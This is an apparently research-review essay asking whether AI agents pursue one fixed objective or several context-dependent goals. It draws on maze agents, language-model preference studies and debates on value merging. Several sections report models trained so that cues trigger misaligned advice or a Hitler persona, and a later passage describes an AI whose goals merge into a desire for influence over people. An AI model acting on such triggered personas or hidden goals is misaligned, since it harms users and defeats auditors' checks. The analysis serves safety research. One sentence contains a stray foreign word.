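A foraging agent trained on a single reward can behave as if it had several goals. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) adapts Craftax into a survival game called ForageWorld, in which the agent has levels of health, food, water and energy. The reward is highest, at 0.5 points per step, when all four levels are above half, and it drops by 0.2 for each level that falls below half. An agent that only maximised this reward would look for food when its food was low and for water when its water was low, without any change in its objective.

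The agents learned to return to food patches they had found earlier. A statistical model of their choices showed that they preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. One score with several terms could describe these preferences. But the model used the history of each patch and didn't test how the preferences changed with thirst or tiredness, so it doesn't show whether the weights on those terms stay the same.

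The researchers also predicted an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead more accurately from its internal state than from its average movement. This worked only in agents that were also trained to track their own position. The result suggests planning, but an agent's present position and habits might also reveal roughly where it will be later. In a later article of the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that it is very hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is planning a route to food or deciding where to go from moment to moment.

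### An experiment that would join the two

Brown and Young measured preferences without looking for their causes. Bush changed an agent's weights but did not measure how it trades one goal off against another. Researchers could combine the two methods in an agent with a memory and a plan they can read, such as the Sokoban network.

The agent would learn in mazes containing one object each, a cross on blue floors and a diamond on red ones. Both objects would earn the same reward, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either on a particular floor. On the contextual-goals model, it should still prefer crosses on blue floors and diamonds on red ones, because that is where it earned rewards for them.

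The experimenter would then offer both objects at equal distances on each floor. Suppose the cross scores 2 and the diamond 1 on blue floors, and the reverse on red floors. The agent would choose the cross 73 per cent of the time on blue and 27 per cent on red. Combining equal numbers of tests from each floor would give an average of 50 per cent, which would wrongly suggest that the agent had no preference. The experimenter should fit separate scores for each floor and check whether they predict new choices better than a single set.

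A difference between the floors could still arise because the agent has never seen a diamond on a blue floor, and so might fail to recognise one or expect no reward from it. The experimenter could reduce this problem by having the agent choose in one context what happens in another, as in the imaginary maze with changing lights. After enough practice to learn which room is which, the agent would stand on a blue or red floor and choose between corridors to two red-floored rooms, one with a cross and the other with a diamond.

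The next step would be to transplant weights from a copy of the agent that received extra training on crosses, equally on both floors so that the training itself didn't teach a difference. Suppose the transplant raises the cross's score by 1 on blue floors, so that the agent chooses it 88 per cent of the time there. If the same component values crosses on both floors, the score should also rise by 1 on red floors, and the agent should choose the cross there 50 per cent of the time, up from 27. If separate goals are responsible, some smaller set of weights may raise the score on blue floors without changing the agent's choices on red floors.

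Finally, the experimenter would read the agent's planned route before and after the transplant, then block the route with a wall. A planner that had come to value crosses more should plan a new route to the cross, whereas an agent with only a stronger reflex might keep walking into the wall.

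## Do language-model agents keep one goal across contexts?

A maze agent's goals come from its training, whereas a language model gets most of its goals from the prompt, such as writing a sonnet or fixing a spreadsheet. If every instruction counts as a goal, the model has context-dependent goals almost by definition, but one could equally say that its single objective is to follow the prompt. It is more useful to ask whether the model ranks outcomes in the same order across different tasks, such as writing a school essay and running a business.

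### One utility function for 500 outcomes

The main evidence for a constant ranking comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each of 23 language models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and measured the strength of a preference by how often the model chose each outcome.

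They then gave each outcome a utility that varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time when both variances are 0.5, and 69 per cent of the time when both are 2. Brown and Young's scores for objects in mazes work in a similar way, but without a separate variance for each object.

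Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent if one set of utilities fits its choices well. In larger models, the utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately and fewer preferences were circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, compared with 25 per cent if choices were random.

In some tests, the researchers looked for signs of planning. They described situations that led to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models came closer to valuing each situation according to where it led, but this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

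These results are good evidence that a large model's answers to a bare question fit a common ranking. But the models, like the maze agents, made all their choices in much the same setting. Averaging over the two orders of the options also hides some inconsistency, because a model that always picked the first option would appear exactly indifferent.

A language-model agent could abandon one task for another partway through a long job without any change in what it values. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to 60 months later, a hyperbolic discount curve fitted its choices closely, while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can reverse its preference as a reward gets nearer, as the maze agent did when it turned from the cheese to the corner.

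### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the remaining inconsistencies are not noise around a single ranking. They asked seven models to compare items from four sets of 50: jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life.

Their test uses a rule that choices should obey if each item has one score and all scores are equally noisy. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than sampling error could explain in nearly every case. Significant violations remained among questions with the same wording and order, so averaging over different prompts can't fully explain them.

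The test doesn't quite rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. That model lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, so it can break the rule without a second ranking. But it can't produce a cycle in which each item beats the next more than half the time, and Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete to spare a male executive, and the executive to spare an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman to spare the athlete.

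Several consistent rankings can combine to produce a cycle. Suppose that a model uses each of these orders a third of the time:

A, B, C

B, C, A

C, A, B

Suppose a model draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random, with equal probability, before each choice and then chooses by it. It will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of this kind, which often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. They counted the rankings with a measure that gives 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 if one of the two accounts for 90 per cent of choices. On the car dilemmas, the count was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.86 for GPT-OSS 20B and 2.57 for human respondents.

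However, a second ranking need not be a second set of values. OLMo 3 7B had a count of 4.86 when comparing city populations, a question with a right answer, so it presumably had several ways of guessing rather than several preferences about which city should be larger. Gemma 4 31B had a count of 3.12 on the jokes, although a single ranking had been enough for its moral choices.

The mixture also draws its ranking at random, regardless of the situation. Chawla and colleagues have therefore found evidence against one fixed ranking in some models, but have not identified a situation that activates a particular ranking. They say their rankings describe behaviour and imply nothing about the mechanism.

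### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured in earlier work stayed stable across translation into seven languages, rewording, new option labels and unrelated text placed before the question. None of these changes gave the model a different task. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task by putting the same pairs of options into a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script, and compared the results with those from the bare question. Each model could reason briefly in that setting before it chose.

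In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, and found a significant difference in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons. The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to the setting, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, against 15 for Llama 8B. This suggests that the effect may not disappear as models improve.

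In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used. The broad order of categories stayed the same, but the order within a category often changed. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region were worth one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 25 to 1 or 4 to 1.

If an agent has a single objective, its exchange rates between the same outcomes should be the same in every context. These results therefore favour contextual goals if the model was choosing between the same outcomes each time, which is doubtful. A model drafting a Reddit post may be choosing what a Reddit user would say, and no lives depend on its choice in any of the settings. It could have the same objective throughout, which is to write something that suits the context.

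The answers to factual questions also suggest that values do not fully explain the differences. Comparisons of countries' levels of democracy and life expectancy differed significantly across settings in 31 per cent of cases, although a setting such as writing a vlog does not change the facts being compared. The setting may have affected which facts the model recalled while reasoning, or how carefully it reasoned.

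### When the choice has consequences

A researcher can reduce this problem by making the model carry out what it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did this with 20 models from ten providers. All of them had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, which looks like a preference about the work itself. But agreement between models doesn't show that any one model would make the same choices in a different job.

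It is also unclear how much these preferences influence anything besides choices between options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports earlier findings that models' measured preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. If one criterion ranked everything a model might do, we would expect its preferences to affect its effort too, unless it valued doing every task well more than the differences between tasks.

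Forcing a model to choose can also create preferences it didn't have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to a moral dilemma, and records those answers separately from the rankings. A model whose priorities vary with the situation might sensibly answer "Depends", and a forced choice would hide this.

One way to test a method of measuring preferences is to train a model to have a known preference and see whether the method finds it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports such a test, in which researchers gave an open-source model two different levels of risk aversion and accurately recovered both from its choices between investments it had not seen in training. This supports the method under the conditions tested. But the model answered with a single token (a word or part of a word), and the paper leaves open whether the same preference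 would persist through longer reasoning, a fuller prompt or a different kind of decision.

### Misconduct that appears with a cue

Stronger evidence for dependence on context comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it give dangerous advice and express extreme views on unrelated subjects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested several ways of suppressing this effect, called emergent misalignment, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They found that these methods work in ordinary tests, but the model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

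For example, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. When users said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when they said they were bored on a road trip. In other experiments, the cue for misaligned answers was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, or a note that the user was preparing materials for a class.

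| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only (Betley and colleagues) | GPT-4o | A coding context | 20% | 65% |
| One-fifth insecure code, the rest ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Format as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Format as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | GPT-4o | Format as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
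| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Preparing materials for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

This looks much like the experiment with the coloured light. The model gives harmful advice far more often when the format of its answer resembles its training data, even though format should make no difference to whether the advice is harmful. As shard theory would predict, most of the cues that trigger the misconduct come from the situations in which training encouraged it, although this model learned by imitating examples, not by earning reward.

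Another of the experiments is hard to explain with a single objective, even if that objective is to give whatever answer the prompt calls for and the model has learned that certain prompts call for bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, each time with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Developers use such instructions during training in the hope that the model will not behave the same way without them. After training, the model rarely identified itself as Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. It also did so at a substantial rate when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which a model following the meaning of its instructions should not do. The shared words seem to have activated the persona directly, although the rate varied greatly between training runs.

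The table also contains evidence against completely separate goals. Training on ordinary chat examples after the insecure code reduced misconduct under the coding cue to 0.41 per cent. If the cue activated a separate goal, the chat training should have left that goal largely intact, as later training did with the old goals of Brown and Young's maze agents. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its responses to particular contexts. The chat examples seem to have weakened both, though not equally.

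It is also uncertain whether the cue activates a goal. The researchers asked the model questions and had other language models judge its answers, but a model can recommend something harmful without planning any harm. To find out whether the model's goal had changed, an experimenter would have to give it a task with several steps and an obstacle, and see whether it found new ways to cause harm when the cue was present.

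### One evaluator, different rankings

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model for the cause of its preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and fitted a utility to each task from its choices. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for new tasks and 0.834 for tasks on subjects left out of its training.

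A probe could do this by recognising types of task, so the researchers changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When the model had its usual helpful-assistant persona, the probe scored harmless answers 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful answers 1.15 points higher. A similar probe on a separate network that encodes only the text still scored the harmless answers higher. The first probe therefore seems to measure how much the model favours a task in its current role, not just what the task is about.

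The researchers also tested whether this signal affects choices. They added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's description and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the size and sign of the edit, the chance that the model chose the first task went from about 1 to 99 per cent. Random directions had no effect. The same direction, found using only the helpful assistant persona, also shifted the choices of six other personas, moving that chance from about 5 to 95 per cent on average.

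If the same component helps rank options for both the assistant and the evil persona, it does what we would expect of a single evaluator. But it ranks the options differently for each persona, so it does not implement one fixed objective. It is more informative that the goals share a mechanism for choosing, and context seems to change the values that reach it. Similarly, the floor colour might decide which targets an imaginary Sokoban network starts its paths from.

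The sharing is only partial. The probe predicted the evil persona's utilities weakly (correlation 0.243), but better than assuming that the persona shared the assistant's preferences (−0.146). In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar probe also predicted preferences, but editing along its direction did not produce the same control. A probe trained on the Qwen assistant gave almost no information about a sadistic persona created by further training. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may compress several personas' preferences into one place, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. If so, extra capacity could produce more separate goals, contrary to the view that better agents become easier to describe by one objective.

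### The character and the network behind it

These experiments raise the question of what the objective would belong to. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its first training on text written by people, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, a user talking to an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

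The assistant could have stable goals even if the network does not. A change of persona would then be more like one character replacing another than like one agent changing its mind. This fits the evil persona, and it could explain why misconduct in one area brings out misconduct in others, since a character who writes insecure code on purpose is probably untrustworthy in general. It also makes the two models easier to reconcile, because a single set of values might be enough to predict the assistant, although predicting the whole network would also require knowing which prompts bring out a different character.

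The account allows that the network may also have an objective of its own, which stays the same across all its characters. Gilg and colleagues looked for a sign of this in probes trained on several personas, and found no preference that all the personas were drawn towards. This is weak evidence against a hidden common goal, because a probe trained on choices between everyday tasks might not detect one.

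Agency outside the persona might also emerge as reinforcement learning grows in scale. An online discussion of the persona selection model raises this possibility, along with the question of how anyone would notice. One commenter thought the可能 question especially important because reinforcement learning might come to use more computing power than the initial training on text. Reinforcement learning rewards results regardless of which character produces them, so it could favour a way of pursuing reward that belongs to no particular character. The models that reason about what a grader wants may be an early example, but researchers would have to see the same aim persist across personas to show that it was independent of them.

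### Errors that serve no goal

A language model's failures might not come from any goal, whether constant or contextual. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. One that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all from variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

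The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because among answers to the same science question, those with longer reasoning were less consistent, although about equally accurate.

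Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so applying this conclusion to much stronger agents is an extrapolation.

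An agent could have a single objective and still make mostly inconsistent errors, so inconsistent results are not good evidence that it lacks a constant objective. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, so there was only one objective to learn. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of their remaining error. The researchers infer that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably through a long sequence of steps.

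Contextual goals could also produce consistent errors within each context. A model that always gave harmful advice in Python format and never in plain text would have no variance in either test. A researcher can distinguish it from a model with one goal only by comparing its average answer across contexts, as Trhlik and colleagues did. They found that changing the job affected answers far more than rewording the question or changing the randomness of the model's word choices.

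The paper's prediction also depends on how well developers specify what they want. Hägele and colleagues believed that the training objective was close to the intended one for these tasks. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable, because better training reduces the other sources of error but not this one.

### Choices without a visible plan

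In the Sokoban network, researchers could read a plan, change it and trace how the network built it. None of these studies of language models identifies both a planner and the criterion it uses to rank plans. The direction Gilg and colleagues found comes closest, since editing it changes what the model chooses. But the model was choosing between two tasks, and the researchers did not test whether it uses the same direction to rank ways of doing a long task.

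An agent's written reasoning is at best a partial substitute, because a model can act on considerations it never writes down. The reasoning may still contain an explicit plan, and researchers can edit the text and see whether the agent's actions change. They could also edit the preference direction while an agent works on a long task, and see whether it revises its plan to obtain more of what the edit made attractive. Repeating this second edit in conversation and in programming work would show whether it changes the agent's trade-offs by the same amount in both.

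## Do several goals turn into one over time?

Both models could be right about the same agent at different times. Training might first give an agent several context-dependent goals, which later merge into a single objective. Ruthenis takes this view and treats shards as a stage on the way to a wrapper-mind. Turner accepted part of it in an online discussion, agreeing that many agents made of shards would eventually maximise expected utility. He called this a fairly mild claim, because such an agent would use its existing goals to choose its utility function and would reject one if it could foresee the results and disliked them.

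Apart from the argument that training selects for one objective, there are three main accounts of how goals might merge. One goal could lead the agent to avoid situations that activate the others. The agent could work out a common purpose behind its goals and adopt it. Or the trade-offs between its goals could become fixed.

### A goal that starves its rivals

Shard theorists expect some shards to be strategic, meaning that they influence the agent's plans in every situation, while others are little more than reflexes. Suppose a person has a strategic desire to be healthy and a craving for sweets that arises only when they see a sweet shop. To stay healthy, the person walks home along a street with no sweet shop. The craving stays inactive, so no reward strengthens it, while each healthy choice strengthens the desire for health. Over time, the strategic goal should control more of what the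 person does.

However, a goal that receives no reinforcement does not necessarily fade. Brown and Young's maze agents were still attracted to their old goal object after a second stage of training in which it never appeared. Avoiding sweet shops could likewise preserve the craving, because it would never be corrected. It would fade only if something else weakened it, such as a training method that slightly shrinks all the network's weights at every update. If the craving lost 1 per cent of its strength each time, it would have 37 per cent left after 100 updates. This weakening stops when training ends, because the weights no longer change. A person with some craving left would then appear to care only about health until they passed a sweet shop.

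The argument also assumes that one goal is already active in every context. If the desire for health arose only at the doctor's surgery, it could not affect the walk home.

### Working out what the goals are for

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis describes value compilation. The agent begins with many heuristics that prompt certain actions in certain situations. It also has a general problem-solving ability, which has no direct access to how the heuristics work. But the agent can notice when each urge arises, imagine other situations to see how it would react, and infer what the urge is for. It can then pursue that goal in situations that would not have triggered the urge.

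For example, a person who fears spiders might agree to spend a night in a haunted house to win a bet. The fear doesn't affect the decision, because the person never pictures a spider. Someone who has recognised avoiding spiders as a goal can consider whether the plan is likely to involve spiders before agreeing.

Goals merge when the agent finds that several of them serve the same end. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up rich and loves expensive cars and silk pillows. The man concludes that he really values status, and would now exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which he would have refused to do as a child. The new goal has replaced the old ones and is not just a new description of the same preferences.

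Some goals have nothing in common, such as a preference for certain fruits and a preference about comma use. The agent keeps these as separate terms, but they can still form a single objective if their weights stay fixed.

The result also depends on the order of events. Suppose someone enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but panics when a spider is nearby. If they live in a country with few spiders, they may decide that they like spiders, and then try to suppress the panic after moving somewhere with many. Someone who had experienced all three reactions from the start might instead have decided that spiders are interesting but frightening. So a researcher who knew all of an agent's original goals might still be unable to predict the merged one.

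Ruthenis gives several reasons for an agent to compile its goals into a more general one. Conflicting goals make it work against itself, consulting a long list of goals takes time, and a general goal offers guidance in unfamiliar surroundings. But Ruthenis later abandoned much of this account in the comments on Richard Ngo's *Value systematization*. If an agent values X, Y and Z, discovering that W explains all three gives it no reason to value W instead. It can use W as a shortcut while still checking its plans against X, Y and Z. For instance, someone who cares only about Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy for their sake. People do drift from particular values to general ones, but Ruthenis now attributes this to forgetting which was the means and which was the end.

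Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to preserve. A person with one rule against lying and another against causing harm may have no way to decide what counts as a lie, or what to do when the rules conflict. Adopting a broader value can let them decide both. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplifying values and conserving the ones the agent already has. Utilitarians give a lot of weight to simplicity, but hardly anyone tries to systematise their taste in food. Ngo expects early advanced AI to lean more towards conserving its values than people do, because saving space matters less in large networks.

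An agent with vague rules has good reason to settle the conflicts it encounters, but it can do so without adopting a new value. As another commenter pointed out, the agent could add an exception for each conflict, much as chess experts' rules become more detailed with experience. Reflection would then make the agent's values depend more on context.

### A bargain between goals

Turner imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its interest in dogs makes it daydream at work, so it ends up with fewer diamonds and less chance to look after dogs. A rule that prevented the daydreaming would serve both goals better.

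John Wentworth and David Lorell develop an argument of this kind in *Why Not Subagents?*, crediting the idea to Nate Soares. In their example, John and David share a pizza and can each veto any exchange of it for another. These are the values they give to three of the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they agree that each will sometimes give up his veto. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If this happens in 10 per cent of cases, each gains 0.1 on average.

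Wentworth and Lorell argue that such agreements remain worthwhile until the pair behaves like one agent with a single utility function. They offer an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof, and acknowledge that it may fail if John and David expect different offers. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley objected that the argument assumes the pair short-sightedly rejects any exchange that either of them dislikes at that moment. A pair that planned ahead might avoid the loss without agreeing on a complete ranking.

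The analogy with shards is also weak because John and David can foresee future offers and keep their promises, while a craving that only the sight of sweets activates can do neither. A planner that considers all the agent's goals would probably have to set the terms of any agreement between shards, which makes this account similar to value compilation. Some goals might also lose their influence. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

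### Paying to end up where you started

A common argument for merging is that agents with inconsistent preferences are easy to exploit. Suppose an agent prefers Y to X in blue light and X to Y in red light. In blue light it pays 1 to swap X for Y, and in red light it pays 1 to swap back. It now has X again and has lost 2. Anyone who controlled the light could repeat this until the agent had no money left.

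This is a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such cases to argue that certain preferences are irrational, because an otherwise rational agent with those preferences would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The standard example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent in the coloured light has no such cycle under either light alone. The cycle appears only when its preferences under the two lights are combined.

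Paying to swap back and forth isn't always wasteful. Someone who pays to swap sunglasses for an umbrella when it rains, and pays again to swap back when the sun comes out, gets to use both. The agent in the coloured light has wasted its money only if it gained nothing from having Y in the meantime.

An agent that foresees the change of light can also refuse the first swap. Its blue-light preferences favour keeping X over paying 2 to end up with X. It can therefore avoid this loss without merging its goals, though an agent that doesn't expect the light to change will still pay.

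### Does avoiding loss require a single ranking?

Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that they do not show this. The best known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. One of these is completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

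Preferences can be incomplete. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar.

Someone could try to exploit such a gap by persuading the person to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. The person loses a dollar, although neither swap goes against their preferences. Thornley's solution is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. The person may take the album, but must then refuse to swap it for the egg alone. This never requires them to act against a preference, because they have none between the album and the egg.

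Thornley's policy doesn't help every agent with contextual goals. Once the light turns red, the agent in the first example prefers X to Y, even if it has to pay to swap back. Under the policy, it would have to keep Y despite that preference. The policy suits an agent that ranks two options only when all its goals agree on the ranking.

Sami Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid sure losses, and take every sure gain, by comparing whole plans and never choosing one that is worse than another available plan. Its gaps don't have to close over time either. Petersen compares this agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. Some gaps may close when the agent faces options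 it had never considered, but Petersen shows that others always remain.

Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* is less favourable to incomplete preferences. It argues that any plausible theory of choice for incomplete preferences will sometimes have an agent prefer X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z, if the theory forbids dispreferring an option that never does worse than the alternative. This exposes the agent to money pumps. Petersen's proofs allow some preferences of this type but assume there are no cycles, so they protect an agent only if its way of forming preferences never creates a cycle.

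How likely goals are to merge in practice also depends on how often the agent suffers such losses. The money-pump argument requires only that a losing situation be possible, but training can correct only losses that occur. Turner similarly argues that the agent with goals about dogs and diamonds, when it reflects, wouldn't spend much effort on becoming consistent in situations it never expects to face. Goals that often conflict are therefore more likely to merge than goals that rarely do.

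### Reasons to keep several goals

An agent might also think carefully about its context-dependent goals and decide to keep them. In a sequel to the essay on fixed goals, nostalgebraist argues that people's values should change as they understand the world better. A child who loves spaceships may become a student of astronautical engineering and later a physicist. A wrapper-mind, whose goal is fixed, would use the physicist's abilities to serve the child's idea of a spaceship.

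The essay also considers a parent who claims to love a child unconditionally. If a machine turned the child's mind into Napoleon's, the parent might not love the result. Turner interprets this to mean that the parent's love was never active in every context, and that the parent has now described it more accurately. A critic of Ruthenis observed that someone who values time with their family would gain little by first spending several years ranking all possible worlds exactly. Even *Value Formation* allows that an agent may stop compiling its values and accept some inconsistency, as Ruthenis thinks people with firm moral rules do.

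These examples show that a thoughtful agent can have good reasons not to merge its goals, but they don't show that powerful AI systems will keep theirs separate. One commenter on nostalgebraist's sequel suggested that an AI with several goals might build a successor with only one, because the successor would be more effective. But the critic of Ruthenis argued that an AI that can copy itself has little reason to trust its future to a new design whose goal might differ from its own.

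### Would an agent trained to want diamonds still want them?

Turner sketched a training programme for an AI that would reliably care about diamonds. Soares objected that training about diamonds alone wouldn't make an AI intelligent. Developers would have to add tasks that require thought, and these would give it other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even its goals related to diamonds might be slightly wrong, such as valuing glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds.

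Soares's other objection matters more for the question of merging. He argues that small differences in how the AI resolves conflicts could determine which goals survive reflection. For example, most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. The strength of a feeling doesn't determine the outcome either. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease. Soares thinks Turner showed that the AI would discover its shards, but not that it would settle on diamonds as its goal.

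Some of Turner's other remarks suggest a partial answer to Soares's objection. If the AI already cares about diamonds, it has a reason to reject any way of resolving its conflicts that it expects to produce fewer diamonds. The critic of Ruthenis similarly observed that few children who care about not killing and being a good friend abandon those values when they adopt a moral theory as adults. But caring about diamonds protects the AI only from changes whose results it can foresee, and another critic of Turner noted that shards may not be clever enough to avoid a bad choice. This protection also doesn't help if the AI valued glittering stones in the first place. Soares's objection therefore makes the merged goal hard to predict, but it doesn't show that the concern for diamonds would disappear.

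Soares added that the original problem was to build an AI that definitely maximises diamonds, not one that makes some diamonds while also pursuing other things. Turner's programme could fail that test and still produce an agent that keeps caring about diamonds as one of its goals.

### What depends on the outcome

If an agent has one objective, a mistake in it can affect everything the agent does. Suppose people want an AI to divide 100 hours of work about equally between medicine and protecting the environment. If its objective gives 1.01 points for each hour on medicine and 0.99 for each hour on the environment, it will spend all 100 hours on medicine. If the objective instead multiplies those numbers by the square root of the hours spent on each cause, so that each extra hour counts for less, the AI will spend about 51 hours on medicine and 49 on the environment. But if the objective leaves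 out the environment, the AI will neglect it under either scoring rule. nostalgebraist's main fear about wrapper-minds is that a powerful one that shared most of our values would still push everything its goal omitted to a terrible extreme.

On the other hand, if an agent has a single objective, researchers have only one thing to find and correct. This hope motivates "retargeting the search", the idea that led Bush to look for a replaceable goal in a Craftax agent.

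However, a single objective may not be stored in one place. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes comes from how its planner works rather than from a stored criterion. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is not one piece of brain matter, one concept or one plan. For instance, a person may feel a moment of warmth on meeting an old friend without returning to the habits that made up the friendship. An agent that had compiled its own objective could still have the original heuristics. If researchers changed only the compiled version, the agent might work out the old objective again from those heuristics.

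If an AI has several goals, an error in one may affect only some of its behaviour. The AI might behave well wherever a harmful goal is inactive, and its other goals might restrain the harmful one. Turner thinks it is easier to get some of an AI's goals right than all of them, and that having more goals improves the chance that some are good. The critic who doubted the shards' judgement replied that the AI might then use only a small share of its power for human values. An error in one goal can also do lasting damage if it leads to an action that nobody can undo.

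Local errors are harder to find. If a harmful goal becomes active in one kind of situation out of 1,000, an auditor who tests 100 kinds at random has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Dubiński and colleagues found errors of this kind in models that passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their bad training data. To retarget an agent with several goals, the auditor would have to find every relevant goal and what activates it, rather than a single objective.

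Merging could also make an earlier audit out of date. Ngo gives the example of an AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy, and later combines these into a desire for influence over people. Its behaviour might be acceptable until then, and the change might come only when the AI meets a new situation, just as a politician may not think seriously about how to use power until after winning an election. Auditors could watch for merging by measuring an agent's trade-offs in several contexts, giving it time to reflect on its goals, and measuring the trade-offs again. If the trade-offs became more alike across contexts, that would be a sign the goals were merging, and the auditors would need to check what they were merging into.
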